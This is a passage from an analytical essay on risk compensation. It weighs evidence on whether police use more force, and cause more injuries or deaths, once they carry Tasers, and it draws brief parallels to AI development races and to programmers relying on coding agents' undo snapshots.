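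Reducing the drawbacks of safer designs can also help, because people are then more willing to adopt them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, Google DeepMind's account of its plans, recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. It also recommends measuring both the safety gain and the performance loss on realistic tasks. Trager and colleagues consider the same kind of improvement, a cheaper way to be safe, and ask what companies will do with the savings.

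Small errors can teach people things they can't learn by being careful. A decision-maker who acts only when 90% sure never finds out what would have happened in the cases that looked 60% likely to go well. Some of those estimates may be too pessimistic, and without trying a few such cases the decision-maker has no way to correct them. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023 for releasing AI systems gradually. It said that a series of increasingly powerful systems would give society time to adapt and let developers learn from experience while the stakes were still low.

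The argument from learning assumes that somebody notices the errors and that the small ones resemble the large ones. A programmer who rolls back a bad change without asking why the agent made it avoids the damage but learns little. Experience with mistakes that are easy to undo can also mislead people, if they come to trust a system with tasks where mistakes are permanent.

### The case that it depends on who decides and who pays

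Economists distinguish two reasons why someone might take more risk: risk compensation, where a given action has become less likely to do harm, and moral hazard, where the harm falls on someone else. In Peltzman's account, a seat belt protects the driver but not the pedestrian, so a driver who speeds up because of the belt puts the pedestrian at greater risk.

On this view, it matters most whose losses a safeguard reduces. A Taser may spare an officer a fight, while the suspect faces the shock and the fall. A coding agent's snapshots protect the programmer's files but not the customer who receives a mistaken email. When a safeguard mainly protects the person who sets the threshold, that person can come to underestimate the true harm of an error, which is what produced a net loss in the last section's example.

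Who sets the threshold also varies. A police department can leave the decision to each officer, or set a minimum level of resistance and review every use. A company can let each programmer choose how much to approve automatically, or decide for all of them. Someone who holds this view would expect the same Taser to do good in one department and harm in another, and would work on rules, discipline and liability before arguing about the weapon itself. In Chicago, officers' use of force rose after they received Tasers and then fell after retraining, which fits this expectation, though one city can't establish it.

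Penalizing people more for their errors may not be enough, however. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game in which each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, which could occur if that player won or tied the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know exactly how long the race would be.

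The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and found no significant difference in how often players chose unsafe development. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common when the maximum was 10%, but from the second round onward that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for how the race was going. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

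People were, however, more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, although this pattern depended on what they had done in the previous round. The researchers looked for these effects only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The players were also gambling with modest payoffs and couldn't harm anyone outside the game. Still, the results suggest that people in a race weigh the consequences of an error against the consequences of losing, and that losing can matter more to them.

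The theoretical study *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) similarly finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. The threshold formula can account for this if b, the benefit of acting, includes the benefit of not falling behind. A large enough b makes even a serious error seem worth risking. Police officers have no direct equivalent of a rival company, but the danger of waiting too long can lower their threshold in the same way.

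### The questions of fact

These positions are compatible in principle. Someone can believe that Tasers save lives when officers use them instead of guns, and still worry about net-widening because some officers overuse them. Their supporters disagree about how often each happens, and evidence could change their minds.

They disagree first about whether total force rises once officers have a milder tool. If it stays level, the overuse argument loses most of its support. If it rises, the next question is what the extra uses replaced. When a department's Taser use grows while shootings, baton blows and ground fights become rarer, Tasers are probably replacing other force. If nothing else falls, the extra Taser use is probably additional force, unless the people its officers meet have become more violent.

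The rates of rare outcomes are harder to settle, and they matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all police shootings kill someone and that one Taser shock in 2,000 does. Deaths then fall as long as more than one shock in 1,000 replaces a shooting. If instead one shock in 200 kills, more than one in 100 must replace a shooting for deaths to fall. A department that fires its Tasers 100 times a year would expect a death every 20 years in the first case and every two years in the second. Three years without a death would be unsurprising in either case, so both sides can remain confident after seeing the local record. The Greens' draft motion called Tasers "lethal", whereas police describe them as less-lethal, and part of that disagreement is about rates like these.

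People who think the outcome depends on who decides have the most reason to care whether rules can keep the threshold for use from falling. If training and review reliably prevent overuse, a department can have the displacement without much of the added use. If officers return to old habits after training ends or supervisors stop checking, the weapon's average effect is a better guide than its effect in a well-run department.

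The last disagreement is about whether any of this carries over to AI. Companies in a race may resemble racing drivers more than commuters, because a small gain in performance can be worth a lot to them. Programmers who use coding agents have less at stake in each decision than a police officer does, and far more chances to grow careless. The agents can't be injured or sued, so their thresholds depend on how developers train and instruct them. A change in one model's threshold could affect every copy at once, whereas police officers change their habits one at a time.

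## Do police use force more often once they have a milder weapon?

Police use Tasers more once they have more of them, but whether they use more force in total is much less certain. In the first randomised trial of Tasers on patrol, total force was 23% higher on shifts when some officers carried the weapon. But those officers drew a Taser only nine times during the trial, so the increase can't have come from shocking people they would otherwise have talked to.

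### American departments before and after

The simplest test compares a department's records from before and after it adopts the weapon. Suppose a department records 200 incidents of force in the year before it buys Tasers and 300 in the year after. At face value, that 50% rise suggests that having Tasers led officers to use force much more often.

But two annual totals can't rule out other causes. A slightly busier year wouldn't explain the increase, because arrests would also have to rise by 50% if officers used force in the same share of them. Changes in recording are a more serious problem. If the department's rules resemble Chicago's, some of the extra reports may describe Taser uses that replaced unreported control holds. Without a comparison group that had no Tasers, there is no way to tell how many of the 100 extra incidents arose this way.

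*A Multi-Method Evaluation of Police Use of Force Outcomes* (Smith, Kaminski and colleagues, 2010) examined Orlando and Austin before and after each city adopted the Taser. The researchers mainly wanted to know how often people got hurt when police used force, and they didn't need to establish whether Tasers changed the number of incidents to answer that.

American police departments probably differ a great deal in which uses of force they count. In the records that Smith and colleagues collected, the share of force incidents in which a suspect was injured ranged from 17% in one agency to 64% in another. Some of that gap may be real, but a department that reports every shove will record more incidents and a lower injury rate than one that reports only serious fights. If a department changes its rule around the time it buys Tasers, its recorded total can jump or drop even though officers behave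 as before.

Ba and Grogger studied Chicago, where the staggered rollout of Tasers provides a comparison group. They found a large initial rise in Taser use, which did little to replace other kinds of force.

### England and Wales

Recorded Taser uses in England and Wales rose by 17,503, or 103%, between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2021. They have stayed roughly level since then, with 33,421 in the year to March 2025. Where the report gave the type of use, officers discharged the weapon in 8% of cases and only drew, aimed or otherwise displayed it in the rest.

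The Home Office gives three likely reasons for the doubling: more trained officers, more devices and better recording. The first two are part of any rollout, so they are compatible with the idea that people use a mild weapon more when they have it. Better recording is a rival explanation. The Home Office labelled these statistics experimental until the year to March 2020, so the starting figure of about 17,000 dates from when police forces were still developing their systems and may be too low, which would exaggerate the rise.

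The doubling of Taser use is also weak evidence about total force. Even if none of the 17,503 extra uses replaced another kind of force, they would be only about 2% of the 812,449 force reports that officers filed in the year to March 2025. The number of reports grew by 9% in that year, which the Home Office attributes partly to better recording and probably also to a 5% rise in arrests. About a third of all the tactics in those reports were handcuffing someone who was cooperating, so stricter reporting of handcuffing by a few police forces can change the national total by more than Tasers do.

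Newer data on which officers have a Taser provide a slightly better test. In the year to March 2024, 43% of officers who reported using force had a Taser ready to use. The following year 46% did, but Taser uses fell by 57. If officers drew the weapon in a fixed share of the encounters where they had one, uses should have risen. But about a fifth of reports don't record whether the officer had one, and many of the extra reports may describe routine handcuffings in which no officer would have considered a Taser.

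Officers listed possession of a weapon as a factor in 65% of Taser reports, compared with 12% to 22% of reports for force of all kinds, depending on the person's ethnic group. This suggests that most Taser uses weren't in situations where talking would have been enough. But roughly 11,700 Taser reports in a year listed no weapon, and an officer who has just drawn a Taser has an interest in describing the encounter as dangerous.

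Officers can also use a Taser too much within a single encounter. Of the 2,557 discharge reports in the year to March 2025, 22% involved more than one firing and 10% involved a shock longer than the standard five seconds, compared with 20% and 9% a year earlier. Two years of newly collected data are not enough to establish a trend, but the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, April 2025 to March 2026*, scheduled for release in October or November 2026, should add a third year.

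### Northern Ireland and the Republic

In Northern Ireland, recorded police use of force has risen sharply while Taser use has fallen. The table's figures come from *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026), a statistical report by the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI). Years run from April to March.

| Type of force | 2017-18 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taser drawn or fired | 346 | 301 | 273 |
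| Baton drawn or used | 504 | 208 | 277 |
| Irritant spray drawn or used | 379 | 458 | 539 |
| Handcuffs or limb restraints | 5,191 | 5,753 | 7,672 |
| Unarmed physical tactics | 5,954 | 11,420 | 13,128 |

In the latest year, all recorded force rose by 20% to 22,827 uses. Taser uses fell by 9%, and officers fired the weapon only 13 times. Part of the overall increase may be due to a system PSNI recently introduced that automatically prompts officers when they need to complete a form. Total force can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to Tasers. If Northern Ireland had introduced Tasers in 2017, a doubling of unarmed force might have looked like their effect in a simple before-and-after comparison.

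The Taser also seems to have a narrower role there. About four-fifths of uses in 2025-26 were at what PSNI classes as firearms incidents. Officers probably have few chances to draw a Taser in a minor dispute, so a lower threshold for drawing it would add few uses.

Police in the Republic of Ireland have also been trying out Tasers. Officers used them 15 times in about six months, with no serious injuries to suspects or police (Finn, 2026, *Gardaí extend taser rollout after devices used 15 times since December*). That is reassuring about the weapon's immediate dangers, but it doesn't show whether officers used more or less force overall. To find out, the police would need to compare officers who have Tasers with similar officers who don't, preferably by assigning the weapons at random.

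### The City of London trial

In 2016, the City of London Police let the criminologist Barak Ariel and colleagues decide at random whether each shift would have officers with Tasers or without. The force, which covers London's financial district, was the first in England and Wales to test giving Tasers to front-line officers more widely. Random allocation should even out day-to-day differences in crime between the two groups of shifts.

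The University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, describes a trial that ran from June 2016 to June 2017, with 400 shifts of each kind and 5,981 incidents. *What Police Wear and Why It Matters* (Ariel, 2019), a set of lecture slides about the work, describes a six-month trial with 678 shifts in all. Both accounts give the same main results.

*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) found that officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers did on Taser-free shifts. Colleagues working with them without a Taser used force 19% more often, and the rate for the whole police force was 23% higher. "Force" included everything from handcuffing to irritant spray, so much of the increase may have been in minor uses of force. Officers drew a Taser nine times and shocked someone only twice.

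Assaults on officers doubled, from three on the Taser-free shifts to six on the Taser shifts. The researchers consider this significant, but the numbers are very small. If Tasers made no difference and each assault was equally likely to happen on either kind of shift, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. In *Less than lethal weapons effect* (2020), the social psychologist Arlin James Benjamin roughly calculates that the effect was fairly small, and points out that almost nobody attacked an officer on either kind of shift. There were fewer complaints on Taser shifts, five compared with nine on the others, but a gap that size could easily be chance too.

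The increase in force is harder to attribute to chance. Ariel reports that a difference this large would occur less than one time in a thousand if Tasers had no effect. But the researchers randomised shifts rather than officers. Of the 84 front-line officers who took Taser training, 58 qualified to carry the weapon. These 58 made up about 40% of the officers on a Taser shift and seldom worked Taser-free shifts.

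The 48% figure therefore compares the qualified officers with a largely different group. If those who qualified were already more willing to use force, some of the gap would have appeared even without Tasers. The 23% figure has the same weakness, since the two kinds of shift had different staff. Officers who had just finished Taser training may also have been more careful about reporting force. These explanations account less well for the 19% rise among colleagues without Tasers, although an officer who helps a colleague in a struggle will also use force.

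The Police Federation of England and Wales, the officers' staff association, rejected the findings. In *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, its vice-chair, Ché Donald, calls six assaults compared with three "a tiny number on which to base such a massive assumption". Donald adds that the City has fewer than 700 officers and an unusual kind of policing, while other forces deal with several thousand incidents a day. Donald also says that officers with Tasers meet more violence because they attend more of the dangerous incidents as a result of carrying the weapon.

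That last objection weakens the 48% figure more than it weakens the other findings. If a dispatcher sends a Taser officer to a knife incident instead of an unequipped colleague, this changes who uses force during the shift, but not necessarily how much force the whole shift uses. It should also leave the unequipped officers with calmer incidents, yet they used more force than officers on Taser-free shifts. The Federation's point about the City's size and unusual work is a better reason for caution. A financial district may have little in common with most towns, and one trial can't establish what would happen elsewhere.

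### Provocation or a lower threshold?

Ariel and colleagues think that the sight of the Taser made people more aggressive. Psychologists call this the weapons effect, after a 1967 laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view. On this account, some suspects see the Taser as a threat and become hostile, and officers respond with more force. Ariel argues that the police probably did not start the trouble, because neither complaints nor injuries to suspects increased. This is weak evidence because there were so few complaints. Benjamin welcomes the attempt to test the idea on real streets but doubts that the weapons effect exists.

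Provocation is a different mechanism from a lower threshold for using force. If the weapon provokes people, officers may meet more resistance and so use force more often without changing their threshold. Each use of force could then be justified by what the suspect was doing at the time. The harm would come from the weapon turning calm encounters violent, and training officers to be surer before they act would do little to prevent that.

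Officers in the City almost never used the Taser, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the threshold explanation, that officers will use the milder weapon itself too readily. But a Taser could also lower the threshold for other kinds of force. An officer who knows that a Taser is available if a struggle goes badly may be more willing to grab someone's arm. Handcuffing and physical holds would then increase even if officers didn't draw the Taser. Having a colleague with a Taser beside them could affect unequipped officers in the same way. If so, a count of Taser uses would miss nearly all of the weapon's effect on police behaviour.

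The trial can't separate these explanations, and Ariel accepts that it doesn't open the "black box" of decision-making. As a remedy, the researchers suggest keeping Tasers out of sight, which would also be a good test of the explanations. If officers with hidden Tasers used no more force than officers without them, provocation would be the likely cause of the original increase. If they still used more, the officers' own confidence would be a more likely cause. After the trial, the City of London Police began looking into a different holster or position for the weapon. The Police Federation of England and Wales regards a visible Taser as a deterrent and wants a much larger study before any police force changes its policy.

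Researchers who watched and interviewed officers found more direct support for the idea that a milder weapon lowers the threshold for using force. *Technological innovation and police officers understanding and use of force*, which draws on fieldwork in three American city departments, describes officers who believe the Taser makes encounters safer, a belief that contributed to its excessive use by young, inexperienced officers. One would expect such overuse when officers underestimate the harm a weapon does, but fieldwork of this kind can't measure how often it happens or whether it outweighs the cases where a Taser replaces more harmful force.

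The trial's relevance to AI also depends on why the use of force increased in the City. If provocation caused the whole increase, the trial is poor evidence that programmers with an undo button will become careless, because automatic snapshots don't provoke anyone. But if officers used more force because they had something to fall back on, the parallel is much closer. A programmer who can fall back on snapshots may let an agent try riskier changes, even if the snapshots are hardly ever needed.

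## Do injuries fall in total or only per incident?

When police get Tasers, injuries per use-of-force incident usually fall, but the total number of people hurt may not. In Orlando, the number of suspects injured per incident fell by about a quarter after officers received Tasers. Officers also reported 60% more incidents, so the number of suspects injured each month rose by about a fifth. In Chicago, where there is a comparison group, police injuries fell, while the change in suspects' injuries was too small to distinguish from chance.

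### Injuries per incident

*Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) analysed 24,380 use-of-force cases that 12 American police departments recorded between 1998 and 2007. After adjusting for differences in the cases and in departments' policies, it found that a suspect's odds of injury were 65% lower when officers used a Taser and 69% lower when they used pepper spray.

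Odds are the number of people injured divided by the number uninjured, so a 65% fall in the odds is a smaller fall in the chance of injury. If 40 of every 100 suspects would otherwise get hurt, the odds are 40 to 60, and cutting them by 65% leaves about 19 hurt in every 100, roughly half as many. Smith and colleagues' longer report on the same 12 departments gives similar unadjusted figures, which imply that about 25% of suspects were injured in cases with a Taser and 43% in cases without one.

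The benefit to officers is less clear. Smith and colleagues found that an officer's odds of injury were about the same with or without a Taser, and about 20% higher with pepper spray. According to the abstract of MacDonald and colleagues' article, Tasers lowered officers' odds too, but the US Department of Justice's summary of the same article reports no link between Tasers and officer injuries.

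Officers choose when to use a Taser, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. An officer can fire one from several metres away, before a fight starts. Once a suspect has the officer on the ground, punching or wrestling may be the only option. Some injuries in the cases without a Taser therefore come from fights where the officer could not have used one. The researchers could adjust for this only roughly, because the combined records showed whether a suspect had resisted but not how violently.

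Using Tasers in more low-risk encounters can also lower the injury rate without making any fight safer. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about two studies that found less overall harm in departments that allowed Tasers at lower levels of resistance. Officers in those departments may have been using the weapon in less dangerous cases.

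Nielsen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and averaged the share of suspects injured by each type of force, giving more weight to studies with more incidents.

| Type of force | All studies | Higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | 59% | 31% |
| Police dog | 43% | 96% |
| Baton | 30% | 41% |
| Taser | 25% | 27% |
| Pepper spray | 20% | 6% |

Across all the studies, Tasers look far safer for suspects than physical force, but in the higher-quality ones the gap is only about five percentage points. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence weak, partly because departments record injuries so differently. They also cite a 2022 review of 12 studies that found no significant effect of Tasers on injuries to members of the public.

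The averages suggest that the benefit of a Taser depends on what it replaces, and so do results from individual departments. In Miami-Dade, where officers had no pepper spray, Taser use was associated with fewer injuries to both suspects and officers. In Richland County, South Carolina, deputies had long used spray, which lowered suspects' odds of injury by almost 70%, and Tasers made no detectable difference. Seattle's officers had both weapons but used spray in only 8% of incidents, and Taser use was associated with a 48% reduction in suspects' odds of injury. Using a Taser may prevent an injury if the officer would otherwise have struggled with the suspect, but may cause one if the officer would otherwise have used pepper spray.

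### Monthly totals in Orlando and Austin

*Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 70,000 people a year get hurt in encounters with police. A weapon that makes the average incident safer could still increase that number if it led police to use force more often.

MacDonald and colleagues also examined monthly injury rates in Orlando and Austin before and after each city adopted Tasers. In Smith and colleagues' version of the analysis, Orlando's injury rate fell to 47% of the level predicted from earlier months for suspects and to 38% for officers. In Austin, the figures were 70% for suspects and 75% for officers, although the result for officers narrowly missed statistical significance.

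These are rates of injury per incident, not numbers of injuries. Smith and colleagues also published the counts, which give the following monthly averages.

| Monthly average | Orlando before | Orlando after | Austin before | Austin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force incidents | 31.0 | 49.6 | 123.4 | 96.5 |
| Suspects injured per incident | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Suspects injured | 15.2 | 18.6 | 43.4 | 31.7 |
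| Officers injured | 5.4 | 3.3 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

In Orlando, 22% more suspects and 39% fewer officers got hurt each month. In Austin, monthly injuries fell by roughly 30% for both groups, mostly because officers reported fewer incidents. (According to the report's text, Austin's monthly injuries rose, but this is based on a mistaken comparison of the period after adoption with the average for the whole study.) Austin's figures are less reliable because some incidents appear in its records more than once and officers were already using some Tasers in the "before" period.

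Smith and colleagues treat the growth in Orlando's incidents as a background trend to remove. They warn that a simple count would link Tasers to more injuries only because total force was rising. Removing the trend is reasonable if force would have risen anyway, but if Tasers caused some of the rise, it also removes part of their effect on injuries. Nobody can check whether they did without a comparison group.

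The counts allow a rough estimate of how much other force the Tasers replaced. Orlando's officers used Tasers about 31 times a month. If each use was a separate incident, incidents without a Taser fell from 31 to about 18 a month. About 13 of the monthly Taser uses would match that decline, and the other 18 would be additional recorded incidents. Those 18 could reflect more frequent use of force, force that officers previously didn't report, or a response to more crime.

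Use of force also rose at the Washington State Patrol, from 269 incidents in the year before it adopted Tasers to 469 in the year after, according to figures that Ba and Grogger cite. Injuries per incident would have had to fall by 43% to keep total injuries from rising.

### Is a probe puncture an injury?

Taser probes can pierce the skin, and researchers disagree about whether to count the punctures as injuries. Kaminski, Engel and colleagues (2015) compared the two methods in *Quantum of Force*. According to Ba and Grogger, they found that Tasers injured 81% of suspects if punctures counted and 32% if they didn't.

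Terrill and Paoline (2012), in *Conducted Energy Devices (CEDs) and Citizen Injuries*, argue for counting them. They analysed nearly 14,000 incidents from seven police departments, more than 2,600 of which involved a Taser or similar weapon, and generally found a higher risk of injury when officers used one. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that 41% of suspects were injured when such a weapon was the only force used.

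Whether suspects' risk of injury was higher or lower with a Taser depended on the alternative. Nielsen and colleagues list Terrill and Paoline's ratios, where 1 would mean no difference in risk. The Taser's ratio was 1.65 compared with physical force and 3.04 compared with pepper spray, but 0.4 compared with a group of weapons that included batons, dogs and guns. Replacing one of those weapons with a Taser would therefore probably reduce injuries, even with punctures counted.

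Both sides say they want consistency. Kaminski and colleagues object that researchers don't normally count comparable effects of other kinds of force. Smith and colleagues, for instance, excluded skin irritation from pepper spray. Where the records allowed, they counted a probe puncture only if it was somewhere officers aren't supposed to hit, such as the face or groin. Paoline replies that "an injury is an injury", and that researchers who count a cut from handcuffs or a bruise from a baton should count a Taser wound too.

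Neither rule measures total harm well, because each counts a person as either injured or uninjured. A puncture should count for something, but for far less than a broken jaw. The National Institute of Justice describes a medical review of 962 Taser cases in which 99.7% of the people had no injury or only a mild one. Punctures made up 83% of the mild injuries. Counting them therefore adds many small harms, but the serious injuries, of which there were about three, could matter more to the total.

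In *Conducted Energy Devices (CEDs) and Citizen Injuries*, Terrill and Paoline also found that injuries were worse in cases with Tasers. But they ranked lacerations above bruises, so a small puncture could count as worse than a large bruise if they classed it as a laceration. Their other measure of severity was whether an injured person went to hospital, which may partly reflect precaution. In the National Institute of Justice's 962 cases, 21% of the people had a hospital evaluation, although almost none had more than a mild injury.

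### Chicago's patrol officers and sergeants

Ba and Grogger's study covers 36,112 use-of-force incidents in Chicago from 2005 to 2015. The comparison group is sergeants and field training officers, who had Tasers before patrol officers received them in March 2010. Ba and Grogger call this whole group "sergeants". In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and required officers of every rank to retrain.

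The table gives monthly averages for patrol officers. Ba and Grogger count an incident as one injury no matter how many suspects, or how many officers, were hurt.

| Patrol officers | Before Tasers (2005 to February 2010) | With Tasers (March 2010 to August 2012) | After retraining (September 2012 to 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force incidents per 100 officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Taser incidents per 100 officers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
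| Suspect injuries per incident | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Suspect injuries per 100 officers | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Police injuries per incident | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Police injuries per 100 officers | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

After patrol officers received Tasers, suspect injuries per incident fell very slightly, but incidents rose by 20%, so total suspect injuries rose by about 15%.

Some of that increase might have happened without Tasers, so Ba and Grogger subtract the change among sergeants. Patrol officers' incidents rose by 0.53 per 100 officers a month and sergeants' by 0.25, which leaves an estimated effect of about 0.28. The next table gives their main estimates, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate that is at least about twice its standard error is statistically significant by the usual test.

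| Estimated effect per 100 officers a month | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All force | +0.277 (0.168) | −0.378 (0.153) |
| Taser | +0.518 (0.067) | +0.511 (0.061) |
| Intermediate force, such as pepper spray | −0.143 (0.086) | −0.516 (0.078) |
| Major force, such as strikes and batons | −0.023 (0.042) | −0.139 (0.038) |
| Firearms | +0.021 (0.015) | −0.016 (0.014) |
| Suspect injuries | +0.072 (0.057) | −0.085 (0.052) |
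| Police injuries | −0.080 (0.055) | −0.225 (0.050) |

Before the retraining, officers seem mainly to have added Taser use to the force they already used. Total force rose by an estimated 11%, though the estimate is only 1.6 times its standard error. Other kinds of force declined slightly, but not enough to offset the new Taser incidents.

Tasers may have modestly raised or lowered the number of injured suspects. Ba and Grogger conclude that Tasers had no effect on suspects' injuries, but their estimates are too imprecise to be sure of that. The estimates are compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 27% rise before the retraining, and from a 27% fall to a 3% rise afterwards. The evidence for the later fall is also about as strong as the evidence for the initial rise in total force, which Ba and Grogger do count as a finding.

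### What changed after retraining

Patrol officers' Taser incidents fell by more than half after the retraining, and their total use of force fell by 16%. By then, the manufacturer had added course material on the health risks of Tasers, including risks to the heart and breathing, and on officers' personal legal liability for excessive force. Both topics could make officers expect worse consequences from a mistaken shock, which in the threshold model would make them use the weapon less readily. But the new Taser model arrived at the same time, so the training may not explain the whole decline.

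Patrol officers with Tasers and better training used force about as often as they did before they had Tasers, at 2.63 incidents per 100 officers compared with 2.59. The estimate of −0.378 is negative because sergeants' force rose from 1.62 to 2.03. If patrol officers' force would otherwise have grown by the same amount, Tasers prevented that growth.

But the sergeants had also retrained. Their Taser incidents fell from 0.62 to 0.35 per 100 officers, while their intermediate force rose from 0.59 to 0.94. Some may have gone back to spray and similar tactics because of what they learned about Tasers. If so, the retraining changed the comparison group too, and subtracting that change overstates how much force Tasers replaced among patrol officers.

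The sizes of the estimates give another reason for doubt. After the retraining, Taser incidents rose by an estimated 0.51 and all other kinds of incident fell by a combined 0.88. One Taser use can't directly replace 1.7 other uses of force. The sight of the weapon might have prevented some struggles, but a shift among the sergeants would produce the same pattern. Ba and Grogger acknowledge that their method can't measure the effect of the retraining, because both groups were retrained.

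The evidence that retraining reduced patrol officers' Taser use is therefore stronger than the evidence that Tasers then reduced total force.

### Officers gained more than suspects

Police injuries fell by an estimated 27% after the retraining, a drop 4.5 times its standard error. Police injuries per incident fell significantly in both periods. Suspects' injuries per incident didn't change detectably in either period, which conflicts with the large reductions that MacDonald and colleagues found elsewhere.

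Chicago's injury rates for each type of force suggest why officers benefited more:

| Most serious force used | Incidents with an injured officer | Incidents with an injured suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate force | 26% | 22% |
| Taser | 17% | 37% |
| Major force | 54% | 41% |

Officers get hurt less often when they use a Taser than when they use major or intermediate force. Suspects get hurt slightly less often with a Taser than with major force, but considerably more often than with intermediate force. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers replaced much more intermediate than major force after the retraining, so many suspects may have been no safer as a result. But officers use these types of force in different situations, and a suspect hurt by a Taser might have been hurt by another type of force anyway.

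The reduction in officer injuries also depends on the Taser ending the struggle. In the incidents that Paoline and colleagues studied, officers were injured in 5% of cases where a Taser was the only force used and in 9.6% of cases without one, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Eugene Paoline*. When officers used both a Taser and physical force, they were injured in 14.2% of cases. In many of those cases, the Taser may have failed or the fight may have already begun.

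In Chicago before the retraining, police injuries fell by an estimated 0.080 per 100 officers a month and suspects' injuries rose by 0.072. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but taken at face value, they mean that total injuries stayed about the same while some of the harm moved from officers to suspects. About three-quarters of the incidents involved at least one Black suspect, and the introduction of Tasers didn't significantly change that share.

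Injury counts also leave out the pain of a shock, which only suspects bear.

### Guns and the limits of the records

Chicago police officers did not clearly use their guns less after they got Tasers. Ba and Grogger examined 733 firearm incidents, far more than earlier researchers had, and neither of their estimates of the change in firearm use differs significantly from zero. In a shorter analysis of the same policy change, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), they again found a large increase in Taser use and no decrease in firearm use.

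But firearm incidents were rare, at about 0.05 per 100 patrol officers a month. The estimate for the years after the retraining is consistent with anything from a fall of more than three-quarters to a modest rise. So the study doesn't show that Tasers replaced guns, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes did. In an earlier training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns against a potentially lethal threat, compared with 7 of 32 officers who had Tasers, though officers may behave differently in an exercise because they know that nobody can die.

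Chicago's injury figures come from officers' own reports, which supervisors must approve. An officer may not notice an injury, or may have reasons to leave it out. The data also exclude suspects who were minors. The city withheld information about severity, so a scraped elbow counts the same as a fractured skull. Even if the number of injuries stayed level, total harm could have fallen if Tasers replaced broken bones with scrapes, or risen if they caused more head injuries from falls.

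Chicago's officers reported an injury in only 37% of Taser incidents, so they don't seem to have counted most probe punctures. If they had counted punctures and reached the 81% that Kaminski and colleagues found, total suspect injuries would have risen by nearly half after patrol officers received Tasers, from about 0.69 to 1.02 per 100 officers a month. Almost all of the extra injuries would have been very minor.

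Ba and Grogger's comparison also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Data from before 2010 mostly support this. Only one of 13 checks, the one for Taser use itself, showed different trends in the two groups. When Ba and Grogger instead assumed equal percentage changes, 7 of the 13 checks failed. Most of the estimates still had the same sign, but the choice of assumption matters when the estimated effects are this small.

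### A later study of police injuries

*Taser Devices* (Podratsky, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, examined total police injuries in 18 large American departments from 2000 to 2019. It compared departments that issued Tasers only to some officers, such as senior officers or tactical units, with departments that issued them to everyone on patrol. Podratsky measured injuries per 100,000 residents, so the results include any effect of Tasers on the number of violent encounters.

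Issuing Tasers to only some officers was associated with a 38% fall in police injuries from unarmed assaults. When departments issued them to all patrol officers, injuries rose again, leaving a statistically insignificant net increase of 7%. Wider access may have led officers into more confrontations, but the data don't include how often officers used force, and departments may have bought more Tasers because assaults were already increasing.

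Podratsky's result conflicts with Ba and Grogger's finding that police injuries fell in Chicago after patrol officers received Tasers. The two studies count different things, since Podratsky used national records of assaults on officers and Ba and Grogger used force reports. Podratsky's data don't cover injuries to suspects, so they can't show whether suspects were better or worse off when more officers carried Tasers.

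## Do deaths fall when police have an alternative to the gun?

No study has established that total deaths fall when police get Tasers. In California, sudden deaths in custody and deaths from police gunfire both rose sharply around the time departments adopted Tasers, then fell back. But American police seem to shoot more people when courts restrict Taser use, which suggests Tasers replace some shootings.

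### California before and after Tasers

*Relation of Taser (Electrical Stun Gun) Deployment* (Lee, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 126 police and sheriff's departments in California that had recently adopted Tasers. It asked for yearly figures, from five years before adoption to five years after, on sudden deaths in custody where officers had not used lethal force, deaths from police gunfire, and officer injuries that led to an emergency room visit. Of the 113 departments that replied, 84 gave usable figures on sudden deaths, and 50 of those had figures from both before and after adoption. Only 21 departments could provide before-and-after figures for gunfire deaths, and only four for officer injuries.

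The table gives deaths per 100,000 arrests, which allows for differences in the size of cities and their crime rates.

| Period | Sudden deaths in custody (50 cities) | Deaths from police gunfire (21 cities) |
|---|---|---|
| Five years before Tasers | 0.93 | 6.66 |
| Year of adoption | 0.61 | 14.1 |
| First full year | 5.96 | 15.1 |
| Years two to five | 1.44 | 9.1 |

In the first full year, the rate of sudden deaths was 6.4 times its earlier level (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 12.8), and the rate of gunfire deaths was 2.3 times its earlier level (1.3 to 4.0). Both rates stayed somewhat above their old levels in later years, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Officer injuries didn't change detectably.

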